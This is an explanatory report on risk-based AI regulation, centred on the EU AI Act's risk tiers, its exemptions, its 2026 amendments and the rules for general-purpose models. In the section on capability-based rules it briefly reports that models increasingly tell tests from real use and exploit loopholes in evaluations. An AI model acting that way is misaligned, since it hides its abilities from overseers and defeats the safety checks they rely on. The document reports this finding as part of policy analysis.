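# Risk-based regulation of AI and the difficulty of foreseeing harmful development paths

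## What risk-based regulation is, and why harm is hard to foresee

Risk-based regulation places more legal duties and official supervision on activities that regulators expect to cause more harm. Food inspectors, bank supervisors and product-safety authorities have worked this way for decades, and lawmakers began applying the approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. It imposes few or no duties for software that recommends films, but many for software that helps decide who receives a loan or a hospital bed.

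*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes supporters of risk-based regulation as hoping to contain the most serious harms without burdening harmless systems. That works only if someone can tell in advance which systems will be harmful. This is difficult with AI because a system's harmfulness depends on its development path, the sequence of technical, commercial and usage changes that make a kind of AI system what it is. Anyone who sorts AI systems by risk is partly guessing at that path.

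### Turning risk into tiers

"Risk" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. The European Commission, in its guidance on product safety, defines it as the probability of a hazard combined with the severity of the harm. The usual formula is a multiplication:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose a shop and a hospital each use a program 100,000 times a year. The shop's program recommends the wrong product once in every 100 uses, and each mistake costs a customer £2. The expected harm is 0.01 × £2, or 2 pence per use, which comes to £2,000 a year. The hospital's program misjudges the urgency of a patient's case once in every 10,000 uses, and each mistake does £50,000 worth of harm. The expected harm is 0.0001 × £50,000, or £5 per use, which comes to £500,000 a year. The hospital's program carries 250 times the risk even though it makes far fewer mistakes.

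A regulator can now draw lines, say at £10,000 and £100,000 a year, and attach different duties to each band. These bands are risk tiers, legal categories of systems that share one set of duties because somebody judged them similarly risky. Where the lines go depends on how much harm the public and its politicians will tolerate, not on the arithmetic. A system's tier can also change when its error rate is re-estimated or when people use it differently. If the hospital's program errs ten times less often than estimated, its expected harm falls to £50,000 and it drops a tier. If shoppers start asking the shop's program which medicines they can safely combine, its risk jumps even though nobody has changed its code.

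Regulators seldom have figures this clean. European product-safety assessors grade an injury on a four-step scale, estimate how likely it is, and look up the combination in a table. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*, found that many scoring systems follow the formula only loosely. Some regulators use three traffic-light categories, while Britain's financial regulator of the time had fifteen categories. The scores often summarise a judgement, and someone who reads only the score cannot see the assessor's doubts. Most assessors also leave out whether they expect the risk to rise or fall, but Canada's banking regulator made its supervisors record this "direction of travel", which would be one of the most useful entries in an assessment of AI.

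### From food and banks to AI

According to Fry, the approach became popular in Britain in the 1990s in response to complaints that regulation was burdening industry. Baldwin and Black (2016) trace its central place in British policy to the Hampton review of 2005, a report on inspection and enforcement, and note that the OECD took it up too. Food safety is a simple example of the approach. Under EU meat-safety rules, farmers and abattoirs tell each other about possible dangers, and an animal that shows signs of trouble gets a further examination. Inspectors know which hazards to look for, such as salmonella, and have tests for them.

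In food and finance, "risk-based" mostly described how regulators allocated their time. They could not enforce every rule at every firm, so they focused on where they expected the most trouble. AI laws tend to go further and write the risk tiers into the legislation. A food agency that scores a business wrongly sends inspectors to the wrong place, but it can correct the score the next year. When a statute sets a tier wrongly, the legal duties themselves are wrong, and the regulator may have to wait for a legislature to change them. Black and Baldwin had already identified that wait as an obstacle for regulators that cannot make their own rules.

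They were writing just after the banking crisis of 2007–9, which many people in Britain blamed on risk-based supervision. The main weakness they describe is "model myopia", in which officials commit themselves to a list of warning signs drawn from the past and then fail to respond to anything that is not on it. Even capable officials can do this, because if following the framework is safest for them, the easiest response to an unlisted danger is to do nothing. Before the crisis, connections between institutions were concentrating risk, while regulators assumed that securitisation (bundling loans into products that investors can trade) was spreading it and making the financial system safer.

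Scoring firms one at a time made this harder to see. Black and Baldwin warn that it also hides small failures that add up across many firms. The same could happen with AI, where a hundred products in a low-risk tier may all run on one model and share its faults.

The crisis is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, though, because Australian and Canadian regulators also had well-developed risk-based systems, and their banks fared far better than those in other Western countries. Regulators can also check their scores. The Hampton review recommended that inspectors visit a few firms at random, but Black and Baldwin think this helps against myopia only if the inspectors set aside their usual framework. Some regulators compare old assessments with what happened a year later, which has shown that supervisors routinely overrated firms' management and controls by about 30%.

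### What a law can attach a tier to

Suppose a company trains a large language model, and a recruitment agency uses it to rank job applicants. The company is the provider (the party that develops or markets an AI system), and the agency is the deployer (the party that uses the system in its own work). The model can also translate, write computer code and answer questions about tax. This makes it a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many systems. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

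In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the legal scholar Edward Parson explains why a law that regulated all "artificial intelligence" alike would work badly. The term, like "nanotechnology", covers a mixed collection of techniques and aims. Rules aimed at everything under such a name catch harmless things and miss dangerous ones, and researchers can get around them, as they did with clumsy attempts to ban cloning. Risk tiers therefore need to be defined by something more specific than the term "AI".

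One way to classify an AI system's risk is by its use, such as ranking job applicants. The EU AI Act classifies most systems this way. Use is closely tied to harm, and lawmakers can draw on long experience of unfair hiring by people. But they can only list uses they have thought of, and a general-purpose model has no single use.

Another is an input, something that goes into making the model. Training compute is the usual choice, because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. Compute is harmless in itself and serves as a proxy for the model's ability, but it is becoming a less reliable one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it compute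 for longer before it answers.

Or the law can depend on a model's capabilities, such as whether it could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. This is much closer to what people fear. But nobody can test a model until it has been built, and the tests are becoming less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

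### Risk and deep uncertainty

Multiplying probability by severity requires a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Workplace-safety inspectors, for example, see enough slips and trips to work out where the next ones are likely. Under deep uncertainty, people know neither the probabilities nor the full list of outcomes. Fry argues that some AI technologies involve deep uncertainty, and that it is a mistake to speak of their "risks" because nobody can calculate the chance or size of the harm. Black and Baldwin complain more broadly that regulators often face uncertainty and that the language of risk hides it.

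Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief, hold that a person can assign one to any event, however strange. Parson discusses the worry that collisions in new particle accelerators might start a process that would destroy the Earth. Some experts wanted a serious assessment, others thought the idea absurd, and no past record could settle the question. Parson says that whether people call such a danger very improbable or unknowable depends on how Bayesian they are.

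The Bayesian reply helps a regulator less than it might seem to. If an estimate of workplace falls is 10% too low, the regulator will see the error in next year's figures. An estimate for something that has never happened can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and many years without an incident will not reveal the mistake. No one can give a specific probability to an outcome that nobody has thought of, either. AI has harms of both kinds. A hospital can count how often its software misses a fracture on an X-ray, but there is no such count for the effects of millions of people taking advice from the same model. If a regulator puts both in the same risk tier, the classification will look equally well founded for each.

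### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, an academic at Aston University in England, explained the problem with waiting for better evidence about a technology's effects. Morozov (2012), in *The Collingridge Dilemma*, quotes Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

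The second half of Collingridge's dilemma results from what he called entrenchment. People and firms adapt to a technology, other technologies come to depend on it, and those who profit from it defend it. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

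Regulation can succeed despite the dilemma. Parson reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes, often where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. A new kind of engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand. Regulation struggled when the mechanism of harm was itself new, when the harm depended heavily on how people reacted to the technology, or when it was unclear where the technology began and ended. He considers AI one of these hard cases.

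Precaution, one of two classic responses to this problem, means restricting a technology before there is proof of harm and accepting that some restrictions will prove unnecessary. Nuclear power and civil aviation both rely on it, with several layers of safety equipment, training and procedure, and Parson counts both as successes. But they had advantages that AI mostly lacks. The danger was concentrated in relatively few, standardised facilities or machines, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle.

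The main objection to precaution is that regulators who do not yet understand a danger may restrict the wrong thing, and society then loses real benefits to prevent harms that would never have happened. Parson concedes that even nuclear safety may include controls that are too expensive or do nothing. He still wants more precaution where the stakes are high, and admits that this would move some power from elected bodies to technical experts.

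Collingridge put more weight on keeping decisions reversible. He argued that if mistakes are certain, we should choose technologies whose mistakes are quick to find and cheap to undo. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) explain that this means keeping several options open, using small units instead of a few huge ones, and keeping fixed costs low so that a wrong choice wastes little money. Collingridge's examples of poor choices included nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, all of which were slow to build and expensive to abandon.

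Small, flexible systems can cost more to run because they lack the savings that come with size, and a society that insists on them gives up whatever only large systems can do. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, go further and argue that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might stop developing new technologies at all. That probably overstates the effect of advice to prefer the more flexible option. The argument has some force for AI, though, where a leading model is a single large investment on which many products depend, and where a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

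The two approaches can be combined. Parson argues that rules made early, when little is known, have to be adjustable so that regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn.

### Four predictions in one

To foresee a harmful development path, a lawmaker has to answer four questions correctly. The people who can know the answer differ from question to question, and so does the time when they learn it.

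| Prediction | Who can know first | When |
|---|---|---|
| What systems will be able to do | The provider | Roughly, from earlier models; better, from tests of the finished one |
| What people will use them for | Deployers and users, then the provider if it keeps usage records | After release, sometimes years after |
| What harm follows | The people harmed, then doctors, courts and researchers | Once there are enough cases to show a pattern |
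| Whether safeguards will work | The provider in tests, then anyone who tries to get round them | Partly before release, the rest through failures |

Even providers can only partly foresee what AI will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues found it plausible that progress through 2030 would slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. A rule that suits one of these rates of progress may be useless at another.

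Use is harder to foresee, because it depends on what millions of people decide to do with something they have not yet seen. Parson expects the difficulty to be greatest for inventions that give people a general ability, as smartphones did. He suggests that officials ask "how might people want to use this capability?" and treat disciplined speculation as a proper part of their work. Forecasts of use can also be self-fulfilling. Genus and Stirling recount Collingridge's example of electricity planners who expected demand to grow and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then responded to the extra supply by using more.

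People can know exactly what a technology does and who uses it, yet still misjudge the harm it will do. In the early 1960s, the biologist Rachel Carson drew attention to synthetic chemicals that build up in animals' bodies. Thirty years later, Parson notes, Theo Colborn and her colleagues showed that some of the same chemicals also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations. Scientists had missed this effect even though the chemicals were among the most closely watched substances in the world. Even the familiar harms of AI are poorly measured. Bengio and colleagues find many documented scams and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

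It is much easier to recognise when a safeguard has failed than when it has worked. Black and Baldwin give the example of a district that has no salmonella outbreak in a given year. The inspectors may have done well, supermarkets may have demanded cleaner processing, or everyone may have been lucky. Similarly, when a provider's model has caused no disaster, it is hard to tell whether the provider's safeguards are the reason.

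Even if a lawmaker had an 80% chance of getting each of the four predictions right, and the predictions were independent, the chance of getting all four right would be only about 41% (0.8⁴). This figure is a rough guide because the predictions are not really independent. Someone who misjudges what a model can do will probably misjudge its uses too. Which prediction matters most depends on what the tiers are based on. A list of uses fails if people find new ones, and a compute threshold fails if compute stops tracking ability. A capability test requires less guessing about what a model can do, but someone still has to decide beforehand which abilities are dangerous enough to test for.

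## How the EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into tiers

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts most AI systems by use, so its drafters had to describe the harmful uses clearly enough for a software company to recognise its own product in the descriptions. The company does most of the classifying itself and must finish before the product goes on sale.

### The order of classification

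A company first checks its system against Article 5, which prohibits a short list of practices. The original eight include social scoring, building face-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or at school. The EU added two more in 2026, which cover AI systems that make sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Applying a prohibition can require a forecast, because a company whose product might exploit people's vulnerabilities has to judge whether the product is "reasonably likely" to cause significant harm. The system's purpose also matters. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that employers may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons.

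If no prohibition applies, the company checks whether its product is a high-risk system, the most heavily regulated kind that it may still sell. Some AI systems are high-risk because of the EU's older safety laws, which cover products such as medical devices and lifts. A system falls into this group if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the older law requires an independent check of the product before sale. This rule required little foresight from the Act's drafters, because product-safety officials had already worked out which products were dangerous.

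The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the product route into the high-risk tier. Software that only saves time, improves performance or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. For example, a lift program that shortens waiting times would normally not be high-risk, but one that stops the doors closing on a passenger would be. The regulation also moved AI in industrial machinery almost entirely to the EU's separate machinery law.

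The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as benefits, credit and insurance), law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat the list of uses within each area as exhaustive, so an unlisted use is not covered even if it falls within one of the areas. For example, the list includes programs that rate a person's creditworthiness but not those that rate a company's.

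Whether a system matches a listed use depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider has to decide whether the system matches before first selling it, and a regulator can assess this before anyone uses the system.

A system that matches a listed use can still be exempt from the high-risk tier under Article 6(3) if the provider shows that it does one of four kinds of minor task. Lawmakers assumed that these tasks would not materially influence a decision about someone. The examples below come from the Commission's draft.

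| Exempt task | Example | What would end the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging contradictions in an official's decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefits decisions for inconsistency | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
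| Preparing for an assessment | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The four exemptions don't cover systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's performance, health, reliability or similar traits. For example, software that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' past decisions could be exempt as pattern detection, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and is therefore high-risk.

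Article 50 imposes transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and an image generator's provider must mark its output as artificial. Many accounts treat the systems covered by these duties as a separate "limited risk" tier. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, therefore count four tiers, while Gasiola and colleagues count three. Three fits the Act better, because a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be subject to both the transparency and the high-risk duties.

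The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. Most other AI systems face almost no duties under it, apart from a mild obligation on companies to help their staff understand AI. The Commission expects this to be true of most systems even within the eight areas of Annex III.

### What a high-risk provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system has to check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make the system keep logs and give deployers usable instructions. The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and a person must be able to oversee it and intervene. The provider then assesses whether it has met these requirements. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. After the sale, the provider monitors the system and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

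Article 9 requires the most foresight. The provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks of the system's intended purpose, estimate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider then repeats these steps as users send in reports.

The provider also has to evaluate reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that the provider should anticipate. A company that sells software for ranking warehouse applicants might ask whether managers would use the same scores to choose people for redundancy. It cannot dismiss that possibility because redundancy is not covered in its instructions, since misuse is by definition unintended by the provider.

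The Article 9 duty to consider misuse applies only to systems in the high-risk tier, so the Act demands the closest attention to unexpected uses from companies whose intended uses it already lists. A provider whose intended purpose keeps its system out of that tier has no such duty, even if misuse is the main danger. Lawmakers limited the duty because requiring every software company to study every possible misuse would have removed much of the point of having tiers.

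### Three tools for one hiring decision

Suppose a recruitment agency receives 400 applications for a job and wants to interview five people. It could use a tool made for ranking applicants by comparing their CVs with the job description. This tool is high-risk because Annex III of the Act covers AI for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Recital 57 explains that such systems are classed as high-risk because they can affect people's careers and livelihoods.

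The European Commission considers a tool that ranks job applicants high-risk even if a recruiter reads the list and can overrule it, because a human check does not change what the tool is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so providers cannot use it to avoid the tier. The four exemptions do not apply either, because the ranking influences who gets an interview and scoring people's suitability for work is profiling.

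The agency might instead buy a tool that only puts the 400 CVs into the same layout and sorts degrees into standard categories. Although this tool handles job applications, it gives no applicant an advantage, and the Commission's draft would normally exempt it as a preparatory task. The European Commission's *Employment*, a web page of worked examples, describes a very similar tool as performing a narrow procedural task, yet cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The slip doesn't affect the provider, which needs only one exemption, but it suggests that even the officials who explain the categories find them hard to tell apart.

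The formatting tool would lose its exemption if it began marking some CVs as stronger than others. It would also lose the exemption if the provider sold it as the first stage of a ranking system, because the Commission assesses linked components together. Otherwise a company could divide a high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts.

A general chatbot is much harder to classify than a tool built to rank CVs. A recruiter can give it the same task by pasting in CVs and asking for the best five, but nobody built the chatbot for hiring. According to the European Commission, the classification depends on how the provider presents the chatbot. If the provider describes it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses become part of its intended purpose and the chatbot is high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the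 provider's advertising shows the chatbot screening CVs.

If the provider has clearly and consistently excluded hiring from the chatbot's uses, the chatbot stays out of the high-risk tier and the responsibility may pass to the agency. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. It is unclear whether typing a request into a chatbot counts as such a change, and the Commission is preparing separate guidance on the article.

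If it does count, the agency would have to document and test a system it did not build. The original provider would normally have to help by giving the agency information and technical access. Under the Act, however, a provider is exempt from this duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The statement that keeps the chatbot out of the high-risk tier could therefore also deprive the agency of the information it needs to comply.

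A tool's tier can depend on who uses it. Software that compares CVs with vacancies is high-risk when an employer uses it to choose applicants. The Commission places similar software outside the high-risk list when a job seeker uses it to improve an application, because the employer does not control it and it plays no part in the selection.

### How the list can change

Lawmakers expected Annex III to become outdated. Under Article 112, the Commission reviews the list and the prohibitions every year. Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove high-risk uses by a delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This is much faster than passing a new law, so it partly answers Black and Baldwin's concern about regulators that have to wait for a legislature.

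The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Only the legislature can add a ninth area or a new prohibition. If an AI companionship use caused serious harm but fitted none of the eight areas, for example, the Commission could not classify it as high-risk by itself.

The European Commission does not appear to have used its Article 7 power yet. It described the power in May 2026 without mentioning any changes made under it, and the amending regulation of July 2026 left the list in Annex III as it was. The lack of changes is weak evidence that the list is still right, because the high-risk duties have not started to apply and regulators have had no chance to see which harmful systems are missing from it in practice.

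*Article 6*, which the European Commission has published online, also allows the Commission to add or modify an exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. The Commission must delete an exemption if evidence of the same quality shows that this is needed to protect people. But exempt systems do not have to meet the monitoring duties that apply to high-risk ones, so evidence that an exemption is too generous will have to come mostly from complaints, researchers and inspections, which may take years.

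### Judged risk and measured risk

The Act defines risk in the usual way, as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no method for calculating it in the Commission's documents, from the 2021 impact assessment to the recent guidelines. Like the legal scholar Mahler before them, they describe the tiers as the product of an abstract assessment by lawmakers. The legal scholar Ebers, whom Levy and Perl cite, objects that the categories are predefined and inflexible.

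Calculating the risk would have been difficult, partly because "probability" can refer to different events. Suppose a ranking tool unfairly rejects one applicant in 10,000 and handles 50,000 applicants a year. The probability of harm is 0.01% for each applicant, and a provider that wants to look safe will quote this figure. But the probability that the tool harms at least one applicant during the year is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or more than 99%.

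The provider may not know the error rate either. If it checks 300 rejections and finds none unfair, the observed rate is zero. A more cautious method uses an upper confidence bound, which here shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. Among 50,000 rejections, nearly 500 could still be unfair. Gasiola and colleagues warn that relying on the observed rate rewards companies for collecting little data, since a company that doesn't look for harm won't observe any. They call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking".

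Gasiola and colleagues nevertheless defend the use of tiers. Someone has to sort AI systems unless the law treats them all alike, and Gasiola and colleagues think the Act sensibly puts severity first. Multiplying probability by severity can hide rare disasters. A harm that would cost £10 million but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year has an expected cost of £100 a year, which would put it in the lowest band of the earlier shop and hospital example. Under a severity-first approach, the regulator starts by asking how bad the harm would be and estimates its probability only if the harm would be severe enough.

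Parts of the Act fit this description. With some exceptions, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, however small the chance that a particular use would harm someone. Annex III lists uses with serious consequences, and the Act exempts systems on that list that are unlikely to affect the outcome. Gasiola and colleagues add that lawmakers weighed the benefits of each purpose and the cost of regulating it, which would explain why emotion recognition at work is lawful for medical reasons.

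This account convincingly explains how the tiers fit together, but it does not provide the missing measurements. The Commission's draft gives such measurements little role, because a provider can rely only on the four exemptions and cannot argue separately that its system is safe. A company with excellent evidence that its ranking tool treats applicants fairly would remain in the high-risk tier. That is frustrating for the company, but fixed categories let a small firm find its tier without paying for a statistical study.

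### What counts as acceptable

Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but, like the classification rules, sets no numerical limit. Levy and Perl contrast this with aviation, where engineers must show that a critical function such as flight control will fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. They propose that an authority set a maximum failure rate for each kind of AI system and define the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a system stays below the limit.

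One test they recommend, RoMA, makes many slightly altered copies of a single input, such as a picture of a road, and records how confident the AI system is in its strongest wrong answer to each. If these scores follow a bell curve, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA can estimate how often a small alteration would lead to a serious mistake. A second test, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs and calculates a margin of error for the average.

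Researchers compared RoMA with an exact method on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact answers by less than 1%, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. These results are encouraging, but the networks were tiny compared with a modern language model. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow the required distribution and that the test does not cover deliberate attacks.

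The proposal suits an automatic brake better than a hiring tool. Everyone can agree that a car has failed if it does not stop for a pedestrian, but there is no agreed list of the best five applicants to check a ranking against. An authority would first have to decide what counts as failure, and statistics cannot settle disagreements about fairness in hiring. Levy and Perl accept that choosing the limit is a value judgement, but their method would at least make an official state it publicly. It would not reveal new uses, because the certificate covers only the conditions the authority specified in advance.

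### Companies that classify themselves

The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, and it saves money if it wrongly decides that the system is not. Ebers criticises the Act for letting providers largely certify themselves, and Levy and Perl also cite Wachter, who argues that industry lobbying produced broad exemptions in Article 6(3). A provider can benefit from this without lying, by describing an ambiguous tool as "supporting" recruiters, choosing the most favourable exemption and waiting to see whether anyone objects.

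Several checks limit how providers use the exemptions. A provider that claims one must record its reasons before selling the system, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wants the exemptions interpreted narrowly, and the profiling rule makes most tools that evaluate people ineligible. Authorities can also reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. Providers seem to be the only ones who could do the initial sorting, since no regulator has enough staff to examine every AI product before sale.

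These checks depend on authorities knowing which systems to examine, and the 2026 amendments made that slightly harder. Providers still have to register exempt systems in a database that outsiders can see, but they no longer have to include a summary of their reasons for claiming the exemption.

Honest companies may also struggle to classify their products. In 2023, when the Act was still a draft, the German organisation appliedAI assessed 106 AI systems used in business. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as below that tier, but could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could have been anything from 18% to 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. appliedAI selected the systems itself, so these percentages do not describe the whole market. The final exemptions and the Commission's draft guidelines should have settled some of the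 doubtful cases since then, but the study shows why the Commission needed so many pages of examples.

### Rights on a scale of severity

The EU's product-safety laws mostly concern physical injury, while the AI Act also protects fundamental rights such as privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Gasiola and colleagues cite several legal scholars, among them Yeung and Bygrave, who doubt that anyone can measure harm to such rights. A person who loses a job because of a biased ranking may never learn of the bias. Even known harms are hard to compare, since it is unclear how many privacy violations would be as bad as one case of discrimination. The Commission concluded in its impact assessment that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights.

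Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts already make such comparisons. In one case, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to another country. Where money is unsuitable, they suggest ranking harms by severity, using the many decisions in which judges have given one right priority over another.

Ranking harms by severity helps a regulator decide which to examine first, but the regulator cannot simply multiply the ranks by probability to calculate risk. Suppose harm A has a severity of 2 and a probability of 30%, while harm B has a severity of 3 and a probability of 19%. Multiplying gives 0.60 for A and 0.57 for B, so A looks riskier. If the regulator changes B's severity from 3 to 10, the severity ranking stays the same, but B's score rises to 1.9 and B now looks riskier. The result depends on how far apart the severities are, which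 a ranking does not show. This is another argument for judging severity first and treating probability separately.

Some critics think better measurement would not be enough. Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who has studied the Act's rules on workplace AI, argues that a framework modelled on product safety does not adequately address the power imbalance between employers and workers. A perfectly accurate monitoring system can still give a manager too much control over staff. Yusifli therefore recommends additional laws for particular sectors. That seems reasonable for employment, where the Act makes providers improve a tool but usually lets the employer decide whether to use it.

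### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but most duties for high-risk systems have not started. They were due to apply to Annex III uses on 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because lawmakers had misjudged how quickly their own institutions could prepare.

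The main delay concerned harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a standard can specify how to test for it. Without standards, each provider must interpret such words itself, and the authorities may disagree with its interpretation.

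The Commission originally asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that deadline. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities and assessment systems that the Act requires. The Commission itself should have published guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* that the final version was due by the end of 2026.

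In the amending regulation, lawmakers concluded that keeping the original dates would have raised companies' costs too much and endangered the introduction of the rules. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had hoped to agree in April 2026 but could not settle which regulated products the Act should cover. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, and the Official Journal records the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin.

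The delay has a lasting effect because the Act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin. A ranking tool first sold in November 2027 will not have to meet them until its provider significantly changes its design, and the provider can keep selling new copies in the meantime. Systems made for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The original Act contained a similar exception, but the postponement gives providers of Annex III systems another 16 months to qualify for it.

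## Uses and models the EU tiers did not anticipate

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act with no rules for general-purpose models. The draft sorted systems by intended purpose, but these models have no single purpose. National governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on them during the negotiations, according to the Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025).

Suppose a small firm had built a CV-ranking tool on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI began offering to businesses in 2020. Under the proposal, the firm would have been the provider of a high-risk system and would have had to check training data it had never seen. OpenAI could have checked the data and repaired the model, but it would have had no obligations because it had not made GPT-3 for hiring.

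### From the first draft to the final deal

Governments noticed the problem within months. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of the EU, circulated the first draft article on "general purpose AI systems". The draft favoured the companies that made these systems, because selling one would not by itself create any duties, and whoever gave it a high-risk purpose would become the provider.

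After taking over the chair, France reversed this in May 2022. The version ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, under Czech chairmanship, extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone could use in a high-risk way. The Commission would first work out how to adapt the requirements, and a provider could avoid them by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions.

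OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before the ministers met. Diplomats had already settled the wording of the Council's text, so the chatbot did not influence it. Parliament was still working on its own position and had time to react. In June 2023 it voted 499 to 28 for separate duties on "foundation models", its name for large models that other products build on. Their makers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy, whatever anyone used the models for.

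In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected, wanting the law to regulate uses and leave model makers to "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They feared that strict rules would hold back European developers such as Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. They also argued that the danger lies in how people apply a model, which is partly true, since a model does no harm until someone runs it. But a firm that rents a model cannot fix a fault inside it, and a law that regulated only uses would have made that firm responsible for the fault.

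Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. It gave every maker of a general-purpose model a few basic duties and added more demanding ones for makers of the most capable models.

### Who had seen the gap

In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told the Commission that the Act should cover systems with many purposes, such as GPT-3. That month researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which warned that every product built on a foundation model inherits the model's defects. In March 2022 the legal scholar Lilian Edwards argued in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute that the draft Act treated an AI system as a finished product from one maker, when in practice several companies shape it in turn.

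The Commission's drafters therefore failed to foresee something that was already on sale when they published. From the summer of 2021, though, the main failure was that people did not act on what they knew. Slovenia's draft shows that governments understood the issue a year before ChatGPT and at first chose to exempt the model makers.

Those who gave the warnings correctly predicted that one model would serve many purposes, but they did not foresee that the public would soon choose those purposes by typing requests into a chatbot. Of the four predictions a lawmaker has to make, the one about use failed. The delay also had a benefit, because the 2022 text would have applied rules for hiring tools and medical devices to models with no particular use. The final chapter suits those models better.

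### The rules for models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give useful information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model openly are mostly exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, such as serious damage to public health or security that spreads through the many products using one model.

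A provider whose model falls into the systemic-risk category must test it, including by deliberately attacking it. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from intruders. Most large providers have signed a Code of Practice that sets out how to meet these requirements.

Models enter the category in two ways. The first is by having "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass that threshold.

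The second way is a decision by the Commission, which can designate a model below the compute threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII tells the Commission what to weigh:

- the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
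- test results, including how autonomous the model is, how well it learns new tasks and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market
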